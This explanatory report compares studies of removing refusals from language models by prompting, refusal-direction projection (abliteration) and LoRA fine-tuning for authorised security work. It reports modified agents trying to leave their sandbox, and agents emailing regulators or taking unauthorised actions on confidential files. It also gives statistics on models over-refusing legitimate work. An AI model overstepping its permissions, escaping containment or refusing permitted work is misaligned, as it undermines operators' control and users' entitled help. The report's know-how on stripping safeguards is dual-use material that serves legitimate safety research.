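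According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its "High" risk level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no real undiscovered flaws, and that better supporting software might have drawn out more skill. The result also covers only one model from 2025. A year later, OpenAI's newer models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so current models may have more skill for fine-tuning to expose.

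Despite this finding, refusals may still get in the way of defenders. A model may be more likely to refuse to analyse logs and malware from a real investigation than to refuse a capture-the-flag puzzle, which is plainly an exercise.

### Why larger models have more to expose

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked at how the amount of hidden capability changes with a model's size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that capability as

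*E* = *c* × *a*,

where *c* is the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with and *a* is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related, less dangerous knowledge.

Researchers removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models using fine-tuning and removal of a refusal direction. Accuracy barely changed, but compliance rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The gap is the difference in accuracy × compliance before and after the safeguards are removed, so when accuracy stays the same, it equals accuracy times the rise in compliance. Llama's accuracy on the biology questions was about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 405-billion-parameter one. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 in the small model and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 in the large one.

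The gap therefore grows mainly because larger models know more. Tests of the original models don't reveal this growth, because *E* stayed below 0.05 for nearly all of those models, whatever their size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place.

Low scores on this measure can be misleading, because a model that guessed every answer would get about 25% of the questions right and, at 95% compliance, would score 0.24 with no dangerous knowledge. The formula also assumes that a model is as competent on dangerous requests as on the safer questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could overstate the danger, and that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

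These results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that removing refusals did not raise its model's cybersecurity scores. FAR.AI measured willingness to answer questions about attacks and combined it with factual knowledge, whereas OpenAI measured completion of challenges that its model was already willing to attempt. A model can therefore have a large safety gap but little practical skill at breaking into systems.

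Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers, a problem that removing a direction mostly avoided. On harmless trivia questions, a judging model typically rated the fine-tuned Llama models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. This happened with both harmless and harmful training data, so the loss of refusals was probably not the cause. OpenAI's model kept its general ability under a different and much more expensive kind of training, which also suggests that the method matters. The multiple-choice scores did not show the drop in quality, so a security team that relied on them would have missed it.

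## Four kinds of intervention compared on authorised security tasks

A security team that wants fewer refusals can reword its prompts, alter a model's activations while it runs, or fine-tune the model. Most studies examine only one of these methods and choose their own models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Ablating Safety*, from May 2026, compared all three on the same small models and prompts. Fine-tuning on security examples nearly doubled the models' scores on security tasks. Removing a refusal direction hardly improved those scores and made the models much more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

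### The test

The main experiment used three chat models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each model received 60 prompts:

- 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing code that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, or analysing a patch.
- 20 general tasks, including arithmetic, logic and data formatting.
- 10 out-of-scope probes, which asked in general terms for help with unauthorised activity.

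The researchers ran these prompts on the original models and on ten variants, which produced 1,980 responses. In one variant, the prompt stated that the work was authorised. Several others used projection, the operation from the 2024 experiment that removes the part of an activation lying along a chosen direction. Some removed one or more refusal directions, and some removed other directions as controls. The remaining variants were trained with LoRA on 240 authorised security examples, 480 harmless general examples, or both.

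Responses were scored by fixed rules. Each security task had a list of concepts that a good answer should mention, and the score was the share of them that appeared. An answer that mentioned three of four concepts would score 0.75, whether or not its code worked. An answer to an out-of-scope probe counted as unsafe compliance if it contained procedural language (wording that reads like instructions) and no refusal phrase.

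| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt states authorisation | 0.47 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed (rank 4) | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| LoRA on general examples only | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
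| LoRA on security tasks only | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| LoRA to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| LoRA to suppress refusals, plus general examples | 0.84 | 0% | 0.86 | 0.27 |

These figures are averages over the three models. With ten probes and three models, each version has 30 responses, so an unsafe compliance rate of 0.10 means 3 unsafe responses and 0.47 means 14.

### Separating refusals from skill

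LoRA training on security tasks eliminated refusals and raised the security score by 0.41. The original models had refused too few tasks for eliminating refusals to account for the whole gain.

Suppose that a refused task scores zero. The original models answered 83% of the security tasks and averaged 0.46 over all of them, so their average on the tasks they answered was

0.46 / 0.83 ≈ 0.55.

If they had answered every task at that standard, they would have scored about 0.55. Removing refusals therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the gain, and the other 0.32 comes from better answers.

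Even if the models had perfectly answered every task they refused, the total would have risen by only 0.17, to 0.63, still well below 0.87.

A more serious objection is that the rules detected only explicit refusal phrases. If the original models often deflected, some of their low-scoring "answers" were really refusals, and the calculation gives refusals too little weight. For refusals and deflections to explain the whole gain, the share *r* of tasks that the models avoided would have to satisfy

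0.46 / (1 − *r*) = 0.87,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.47. The original models would have had to avoid nearly half of the tasks, almost three times the share that the rules detected. Small models probably don't deflect that often on requests to repair code, although nobody checked the responses by hand.

The same division shows that the other interventions barely changed the quality of the answers. The average score on answered tasks was about 0.53 when the prompt stated authorisation and 0.56 after removing either one refusal direction or four, compared with 0.55 originally. Projection led the models to attempt a few more tasks, which they did about as well as before.

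### What the fine-tuned models learned

The LoRA-trained models may have learned more about security or just what kind of answer scores well. A model that habitually names the flaw, the fix and a way to test the fix will mention more of the required concepts, even if it doesn't understand the flaw any better.

Some of the improvement probably came from the form of the answers. Training on security tasks alone raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.83, and security examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic or logic. They could teach it to answer directly and keep to the requested format, which would help on both security and general tasks.

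This question is part of the debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to give. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters point out that a few examples can be enough to adapt a model to complex tasks, while critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive further training. A large gain from 240 examples fits the hypothesis, but a score based on which concepts an answer mentions can't show whether the model has gained a new ability or a new style.

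Running the code is a better test. The researchers gave several versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model four repair tasks and checked the results with automated tests. The original passed one. The version trained on security tasks, the version trained to suppress refusals and the version with four refusal directions removed each passed two. The original returned code for all four tasks, so its three failures were not refusals.

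LoRA training therefore added one working repair across the four tasks, which is much less impressive than its score of 0.87. The version with four directions removed did equally well on these tasks, despite scoring far lower on the main test. With only four tasks, this may be chance, but it may also mean that the concept score is a poor guide to whether a repair works.

Suppressing refusals had no advantage over ordinary task training. The LoRAs for the two methods each used 240 security examples, and both had a security score of 0.87, refused no security tasks and had an unsafe compliance of 0.13. A team with good examples of its own work may have no reason to target refusals.

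### The random-direction control

Any change to a model's activations can alter its output, even one unrelated to refusal. To check for this, researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. If removing the random direction has the same effect as removing the refusal direction, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

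In other experiments, the control has given the result researchers would hope for. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. Substituting random directions produced no clear systematic change, although the researchers ran that control only once.

*Ablating Safety* compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction as a control. Both reduced refusals of security tasks from 17% to 11%, and the security scores were close, at 0.50 and 0.47 respectively. But unsafe compliance rose to 0.47 with the refusal direction removed, while it stayed at 0.10 with the random direction removed. The increase in harmful answers was therefore specific to the refusal direction, but removing a random direction gave most of the same small benefit for security work.

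The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because removing a random direction usually changes an activation very little. In a space with *d* dimensions, a typical random direction accounts for about 1/√*d* of an activation's length, or 3% when *d* is 1,000. A refusal direction may account for much more, so some of the effect of removing it could come from the size of the change. To rule this out, the experiment would need a control that removed an equally large component.

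Even so, removing a random direction could change the security score considerably. On a smaller set of prompts, doing this at different depths in the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave scores from 0.43 to 0.68. In the main experiment, removing the refusal direction raised the score by only 0.04 over the original. That figure averages over more responses and should be steadier, but it is still too small to count as a reliable benefit.

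The prompts used to calculate the refusal direction also mattered, so two teams that both claim to have removed "the refusal direction" could get quite different models. A direction calculated from topic-matched prompts raised unsafe compliance to 0.30 and lowered the security score to 0.43.

Removing four directions reduced security refusals slightly more than removing one did, yet unsafe compliance stayed at the original 0.10. This is the most puzzling result, because if the four included the single direction, removing them should have weakened refusals of harmful requests at least as much. Perhaps the four didn't include it, or perhaps removing the others changed how the rest of the model responded. The results don't show which, so it would be premature to treat this method as a safe way to remove refusals.

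### Harmless examples and harmful answers

LoRA needs a different control because training on any examples can change a model. The researchers trained one version only on the 480 general examples, which they called retention data because it was meant to preserve ordinary skills. If that version had matched the security-trained ones, the content of the security examples would not have mattered.

After training on data that contained neither attacks nor security work, the models' security score was 0.50, compared with 0.87 after training on security tasks, so the large gain depended on security examples. But their unsafe compliance on harmful probes rose to 0.30, or 9 responses in 30, which was more than twice the level after security training.

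Adding the same general examples to refusal-suppression training had a similar effect. The general score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and unsafe compliance rose from 0.13 to 0.27. The "retention" data helped the models keep their general skills but not their refusals. A team that adds harmless examples to its training data as a precaution might therefore get a model that complies with more unsafe requests.

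Other research makes this result plausible. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on ordinary instruction data weakens safety behaviour. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety behaviour in a Gemma model and a Llama model, although less than training on harmful data did.

The effect does not always occur. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models with LoRA on harmless tasks such as mathematics and science questions. Harmful responses generally became more common early in training, then less common again. By the end, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, became more harmful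 on average. The models in *Ablating Safety* were also small. The one with 3 billion parameters showed no unsafe compliance after LoRA training, so all of LoRA's spillover came from the two smaller models.

### Weighing usefulness against spillover

*Ablating Safety* plots each model version by its security score and its unsafe compliance. One version is clearly preferable to another if it is more useful and no less safe. By that standard, removing four directions is better than removing one, because it scores slightly higher with far less unsafe compliance. Training on security tasks also gives a higher score and less unsafe compliance than removing one direction.

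The choice between LoRA and the original is less automatic, because LoRA is more useful but complied with slightly more of the probes. It depends on how much harm a team thinks the extra compliance could do. Suppose a team is willing to give up *w* points of security score to avoid one point of unsafe compliance. An intervention is then worthwhile if

change in security score − *w* × change in unsafe compliance > 0.

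Removing one refusal direction gives 0.04 − 0.37*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below about 0.11. The team would therefore have to treat a point of unsafe compliance as at most about one-ninth as important as a point of security score. LoRA on security tasks gives 0.41 − 0.03*w*, which is positive for *w* up to about 14.

That second limit is very uncertain because the 0.03 comes from a single response out of 30. If the true increase in unsafe compliance were 0.20, LoRA would be worthwhile only for *w* below about 2. The right value of *w* also depends on who can use the model. Spillover is a smaller risk for a laboratory that runs the model for three trusted analysts than for a company that gives it to thousands of customers.

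### Why the numbers need care

Ten probes are too few to establish that a model is safe. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data with known answers to test common ways of calculating error bars. On small test sets, the usual methods gave intervals that were too narrow. These included the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. *Ablating Safety* uses the bootstrap for its intervals.

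The largest Qwen model complied with none of the ten probes after LoRA training. Every bootstrap resample of those ten zeros also contains ten zeros, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 28%. The model might therefore comply with a quarter of such requests without the test detecting it.

Averaging over three models helps only a little, because they all received the same ten probes. The difference between 0.10 for the original and 0.13 for task-trained LoRA is well within chance. The rise to 0.47 after removing one refusal direction is more convincing, and it reappeared when the researchers ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model three more times with some randomness in its word choice:

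| Repeated runs, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| LoRA on security tasks only | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The benefits of projection nearly disappeared in these runs, but the gain from LoRA remained. The repeats did not include LoRA trained only on general examples, so the unsafe compliance of 0.30 for that method comes from a single run.

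The scoring rules also add uncertainty. A model that answers a probe with steps for getting permission from a system's owner might be scored as unsafe because its answer contains instructions and no refusal phrase. Fine-tuning could make this error more common by teaching a model to write in steps. More elaborate scoring can also be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with a single letter also answered harmful requests that way, and that Llama Guard classified many of those meaningless answers as unsafe. Counting refusals and counting harmful answers also led to different conclusions about the same models.

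The LoRA training examples were synthetic, and the researchers confirmed only that none shared an identifier with a test prompt. This rules out direct reuse, but test questions could still closely resemble training questions. A team whose incidents differ from the training data might therefore see a much smaller gain than the one measured by the security score.

A pilot experiment raises more doubts about projection. It used 26 of the prompts and added a fourth model, SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters. Removing one refusal direction raised SmolLM2's security score from 0.29 to 0.32 but lowered the scores of all three Qwen models:

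| Model | Pilot, before | Pilot, after | Main experiment, before | Main experiment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.39 | about 0.46 | about 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published averages. In the two larger models, the same kind of intervention lowered scores in one experiment and raised them in the other, so its effect depends heavily on the prompts or the test conditions.

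The two experiments also gave inconsistent results for the unmodified 0.5-billion-parameter model. It complied with four of the pilot's six probes, but the averages from the main experiment imply that it complied with only three of ten. If the six probes were among the ten, as the paper's description suggests, the same procedure could not have produced both counts. The researchers may have changed how they generated or scored the responses. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

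Results from such small models may not apply to the much larger ones a security team would probably use. Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models have more dangerous knowledge behind their refusals, and the same could be true of defensive skill. A large model that refused half of a team's requests might gain much more from projection than these models did. The researchers also removed refusal directions only from activations while the models ran, so they did not directly measure abliterated models.

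### Stating that the work is authorised

Telling the models that a task was authorised reduced refusals from about 15 responses in 90 to 10. But Campbell and colleagues found that models at the student competition refused prompts claiming authorisation more often than other prompts.

Some of this could be because the students mentioned authorisation mostly in riskier requests. *Ablating Safety* tested the statement's effect more fairly, by comparing the same tasks with and without it, and found only a tiny benefit. Removing a random direction gave the same refusal rate and security score, so the statement may have helped no more than an arbitrary change to the model would.

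A third study also held the task constant and found a large effect in the other direction. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, asked a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. The model produced 32 usable patches when the prompt used ordinary code-review wording and 13 when it described an authorised security review. "Usable" meant only that software could extract a patch from the response, so the missing 19 may include badly formatted answers as well as refusals.

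The wording also affected the accuracy of the model's answers. When Li and colleagues asked the same model to name the type of weakness in a piece of code, about 97% of its responses were usable across the different wordings, but it named the right type in 23% of cases with ordinary wording and 17% with authorised wording.

The model may have reacted to the mention of a security review in the authorised prompts rather than to the permission itself. Newer or larger models may also have learned to distrust statements of permission when the small Qwen models had not, though none of these studies tested this. A team already using a model can try the same tasks with and without the statement, and compare the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

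## Modified models compared with their originals

At the student competition, Llama refused about a third as many requests as Claude. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Comparing a model with an abliterated copy of itself removes most of those differences. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026 and found changes in the models' work that a loss of refusals can't explain.

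### What a pair controls

The difference between a modified model and its original has three possible sources:

difference = effect of losing refusals + other effects of the edit + differences in packaging.

For unrelated models, the sum would also include everything that their developers did differently.

Packaging, or how a publisher prepares a model's files, can badly mislead researchers. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared an original and a modified model that had been quantised with different tools, and abliteration seemed to stop the model from reporting doubt. When Fafuła repeated the comparison without quantisation, the modified Gemma model reported slightly less confidence than its original. The modified Gemma also came with an outdated chat template (the rules that turn messages into the text a model reads), which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded all of that model's decisions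 and collected them again with the correct template.

Even when a modified model and its original are packaged identically, comparing them can't separate the effects of losing refusals from the edit's other effects. Adding a copy with a random direction removed, like the control in *Ablating Safety*, would help. The paired studies described here compared models that other people had already published and had no such control.

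Comparing a modified model with its original also tests only one particular edit. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a forum post, attributes abliteration's reputation for breaking models to people who remove a direction without checking the result. The amount of refusal left after an edit can also vary. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing one direction eliminated all refusals of harmful test requests in an Olmo model and a Qwen model, but a Llama model still refused 47.5% of them, down from 90%.

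### Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues compared a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model with abliterated versions of each. They describe the study as varying only the models' safety state, but acknowledge in their methods section that the comparison does not perfectly isolate it. For example, the publisher of the modified Gemma had also quantised and converted it.

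The tasks ranged from detecting vulnerable code to patching it. Each prompt was worded as an ordinary code review, an authorised security review, or a review that mentioned subjects such as exploitability. Each Gemma model had 177 Java repair tasks, covering 59 known vulnerabilities in all three wordings.

| Stage reached | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
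| Patch applied to the code | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Program compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Known attack blocked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All final tests passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The modified model produced more than twice as many usable patches, and those patches were also more likely to compile:

- Original: 16 / 53 ≈ 30%.
- Modified: 58 / 120 ≈ 48%.

If the original model had produced 120 usable patches at its own compile rate, about 36 would have compiled. The larger number of patches accounts for about 20 of the 42 additional programs that compiled, and the higher compile rate accounts for the other 22. So the difference was not only in how often the models answered. Safety training might still explain the original's lower compile rate, because it could lead a model to write incomplete patches that count as usable. The two models also answered different sets of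 tasks, so the compile rates may differ partly because one set was easier.

The modified model's advantage mostly disappears in the later stages. When the patched program compiled, the patch blocked the known attack about a fifth of the time for both models. The count of complete repairs, six against two, is also weak evidence of a difference between the models. If they were equally good and the repairs independent, eight successes would split at least this unevenly about 29% of the time.

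Wording made a large difference. Both of the original model's complete repairs came from the 59 prompts with ordinary wording, a success rate of 3.4%. The modified model had the same rate over all 177 prompts, with six successes, but only one came from ordinary wording. On these very small numbers, a team could have got the same rate of working repairs by keeping the original model and describing the task as a code review.

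Results in other languages point the same way. Using ordinary wording only, Li and colleagues tested both Gemma models on Python, C and C++ programs:

| Complete repairs, ordinary wording | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Java (59 cases) | 2 | 1 |
| Python (71 cases) | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ (65 cases) | 7 | 4 |

In total, the original made 15 repairs and the modified model made 10. The difference could easily be due to chance, and each language had its own final tests, but these results show no benefit from abliteration when the prompt is plainly worded. The original gave usable patches in over 95% of the Python, C and C++ cases but only 54% of the Java cases, so some of its trouble with Java may have come from the required answer format rather than refusal.

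For Qwen, the clearest gain was in finding the vulnerable lines of a program. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the lines named by the model that are vulnerable) with recall *R* (the share of the vulnerable lines that it names):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The average F1 nearly doubled, from 2.08% in the original to 3.91% in the modified model, but both scores are very low. An analyst who checked the line that the modified model ranked first would find a vulnerable one in only 6.95% of cases, up from 4.10% with the original.

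Refusals probably don't explain this gain. In a related test of the same skill, both Qwen models gave usable answers at least 98% of the time. F1 also rose with ordinary wording, from 2.18% to 4.48%. In the Gemma pair, F1 barely rose, from 3.84% to 4.00%.

On simpler questions, the effect of modification depended on the model family. When asked whether code was vulnerable at all, the modified Gemma was right slightly less often than the original (57.2% against 58.4%), while the modified Qwen was right slightly more often than the original (56.8% against 55.7%).

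Gemma also remained sensitive to wording after abliteration. As Li and colleagues added security terms to a neutral prompt, the original model changed its answer about the type of weakness for 28% to 33% of the code samples, and the modified model did so for about 29%. The researchers had turned off random word choice in the models' output, so the changes came from the prompt's wording. They tested the models only on defensive tasks, so their results don't measure spillover.

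### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Fafuła chose a task far from both security and harm. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the next week. The models read the same analyst reports and the same transcript of a debate. There were 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, 18 weeks and five repetitions, which gives

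60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model,

or 21,600 for the four models. The pairs were a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with an abliterated version. Weekly share prices are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations, not their skill.

Fafuła preregistered three predictions before collecting the data. Only one, that the modified models would be more optimistic, held up as planned. Another concerned decisions made with very low confidence, but hardly any decisions fell below the chosen threshold. The third relied on a list of words expressing doubt, which Fafuła finalised only after the run, so the results on doubt are exploratory.

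| Modified model compared with original | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that shares would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| 95% interval for that change | 8.5 to 16.0 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The shift towards optimism is convincing for these two pairs, because it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. If the edit had no effect and the weeks were independent, the chance of seeing it in at least 16 weeks in a given family would be about 1 in 1,500. A rising market doesn't explain the shift, because the market was the same for both models in a pair, and the modified models were also more optimistic in weeks when it fell.

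Fafuła puts more weight on the finding that stated confidence rose in Qwen but fell in Gemma. Qwen's increase is substantial, but Gemma's average fell by less than one hundredth of the scale. The modified Gemma did report a confidence of 0.60 or lower in 30% of decisions, up from 16% before. But when given the same decision again, it repeated its answer about as often as the original model did. Its stated confidence would therefore have misled a supervisor who used it to judge how firmly the model would act.

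General damage is an unlikely explanation, since all four models always returned answers in the required format. The optimism didn't amount to better judgement. The modified Gemma earned more than its original when the market rose and less when it fell, which is consistent with a constant optimistic bias.

Fafuła concludes that an abliterated model is a different decision-maker rather than the original without its refusals. The results support this for the two modified models in the study, but they don't show that removing the refusal direction caused the difference. Removing some other direction might have changed the decisions as much, and a more general cheerfulness could produce the same bets. The method behind the two edits is also not fully public, and the models made every decision in Polish and in the same role.

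Side effects can also be useful. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that an original Llama model sometimes left important details of an offence out of its summaries, while the abliterated version kept them. A security team could benefit in the same way if its model tends to soften accounts of an attack. But the abliterated version also complied with more harmful requests, and the success rate of attacks on a standard test rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

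### When a modified model acts on its own

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out, and reads the result before choosing again. Small changes in judgement can add up over many steps. Suppose the original model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its steps and the modified model in 4%. If the steps are independent, the original has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of completing 30 steps without a serious mistake, and the modified model has about a 29% chance (0.96³⁰).

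*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four pairs of models as agents in an isolated environment. Each model attempted 30 security tasks five times. The study also included ordinary programming problems to show whether a difference is specific to security.

| Pair | Security, original | Security, modified | Ordinary coding, original | Ordinary coding, modified |
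|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The modified Gemma models' gains on security tasks don't show that safety training had been holding the originals back. The 31-billion-parameter models never refused a security task, and the modified versions gained even more on ordinary coding. The 31-billion-parameter original also solved none of 100 small programming problems, which is odd for a model of that size. With a strict format for using tools, it failed to operate them in all 50 test runs, while the modified version failed in one. David and Gervais then made the format more forgiving, which ended these failures, but the original still solved none of the tasks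 in that test. Something other than refusal separates the two models, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

An edited model can do badly as an agent. In the Llama pair, tool failures ended 124 of the modified version's 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the original. The refusal direction may be involved. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that steering Mistral, Gemma and Llama models strongly towards refusal also suppressed 82% to 90% of their harmless tool calls. This suggests that the direction affects whether a model acts as well as what it writes, but it doesn't establish that removing the direction disrupts tool use.

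Some modified agents also broke the test's rules, such as by trying to leave the isolated environment or reach outside systems. The modified 26-billion-parameter Gemma did so in 5.3% of its runs, and its original never did. The rate was 3.3% for the modified Llama and zero for the other two modified models. No Gemma model, original or modified, demonstrated that a flaw could be triggered or confirmed that a patch had fixed it, and an unsupervised agent would need to do both to check its own work.

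An agent can also exceed its assignment for reasons that seem ethical. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested agents assigned to summarise and log confidential company documents, half of which contained evidence of wrongdoing. The agents could also send email and export, change and delete files. When the documents showed wrongdoing, the original Gemma contacted outsiders such as regulators in 43.4% of runs, and the abliterated version did so in 6.9%. The overall rate of unauthorised actions fell from 57.8% to 30.9%. In the Qwen pair, outside contact fell only from 7.2% to 5.0%, and unauthorised actions rose from 52.5% to 64.1%.

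The other two pairs in Keluskar and colleagues' study are less informative, because their "abliterated" models appear to be separate fine-tunes, and some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables. But even the Gemma and Qwen results moved in different directions. A security agent will often read evidence of wrongdoing, and its operator can't assume that removing refusals will make it more or less likely to keep to its assignment.

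The original model isn't a safe baseline either. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested unmodified Llama and Mistral models on the same prompts with and without tools. The models refused in text but often broke the rules when they had tools. An original model can also fail by refusing, and an agent's instructions may make this more likely. Campbell and colleagues point out that a security agent's system prompt will probably describe its role and authorisation, which is close to the wording that made the original Gemma produce fewer usable patches. Rewriting the prompt may not solve this, since the agent will still read logs and malware full of the same vocabulary.

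*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that limits on an agent's actions should be enforced outside the model, where software can check each action against the permissions the operator has granted. The text the model reads doesn't reliably include those permissions. The paper cites a model fine-tuned to reject malicious instructions hidden in documents. The model without this training had refused a hidden request to delete a user's account, but the fine-tuned model carried it out, and did so in 78% of such attacks. A permission check could block the deletion whichever model proposed it.

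Permission checks can't prevent an agent from using poor judgement about actions it is allowed to take. For example, a security agent might be allowed to close alerts it thinks are harmless. Nobody has tested whether the optimism in Fafuła's study carries over to security, but if a modified Gemma judged 12% of all alerts harmless that the original would have kept open, and otherwise agreed with it, it would close about 120 more out of every 1,000. None of those decisions would involve a refusal or exceed the agent's permissions. A team could detect such a shift by running the original and the modified model on past alerts whose outcomes it already knows.

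## A military model with its refusals reduced

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 versions of one model with different degrees of ablation. This shows how the loss of skill grows as refusals fall, which a comparison with a single modified copy cannot. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a US company that sells language models to the military. Moderate ablation made their model answer far more sensitive questions with little loss of skill. Further gains in answer rate brought much larger losses, and the strongest ablation lowered both the model's skill and its answer rate.

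### 221 questions from veterans

US Army veterans wrote the study's main benchmark without help from AI. The benchmark's primary author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans looked for questions that soldiers would really ask, that come up often, and that current models are likely to refuse. Because of the last condition, the results don't show how often models refuse ordinary military requests.

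Besides answers, refusals and deflections, the researchers counted "lacks info" responses, where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer, and blank responses, which probably came from a runtime filter.

Software first searched each response for wording typical of refusals, and a judging model then classified the responses that the search flagged. When the researchers used the judging model without the search, it marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because their content triggered its own safety training. Three judging models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. But they were only given responses that the search had flagged, so their agreement is no evidence that the search caught every refusal. The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct.

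Of the 31 public models, only three answered more than half of the questions, and the median model answered 28.5%. A selection shows how widely they varied:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
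| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Claude's refusal rate was only about 8 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's, but its answer rate was 20 points lower, mostly because of blank responses. If a runtime filter caused these, a provider could remove the filter for a military customer without changing the model.

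Turning on step-by-step reasoning cut Grok's answer rate from 58.1% to 16.6%. Latif and colleagues had found that reasoning made a small Qwen3 model comply with more harmful requests, so its effect differs between models.

The answer rates also depend heavily on who writes the questions. The researchers had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 47.3% of these, compared with 12.5% of the originals. The tested models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation above 0.9.

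News coverage has overstated the results. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that agents built on well-known models reject military commanders' orders about 98% of the time, citing a paper co-written by Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner's chief executive. In that paper, 98.2% is the refusal rate of one model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, on questions that the veterans picked because models were likely to refuse them.

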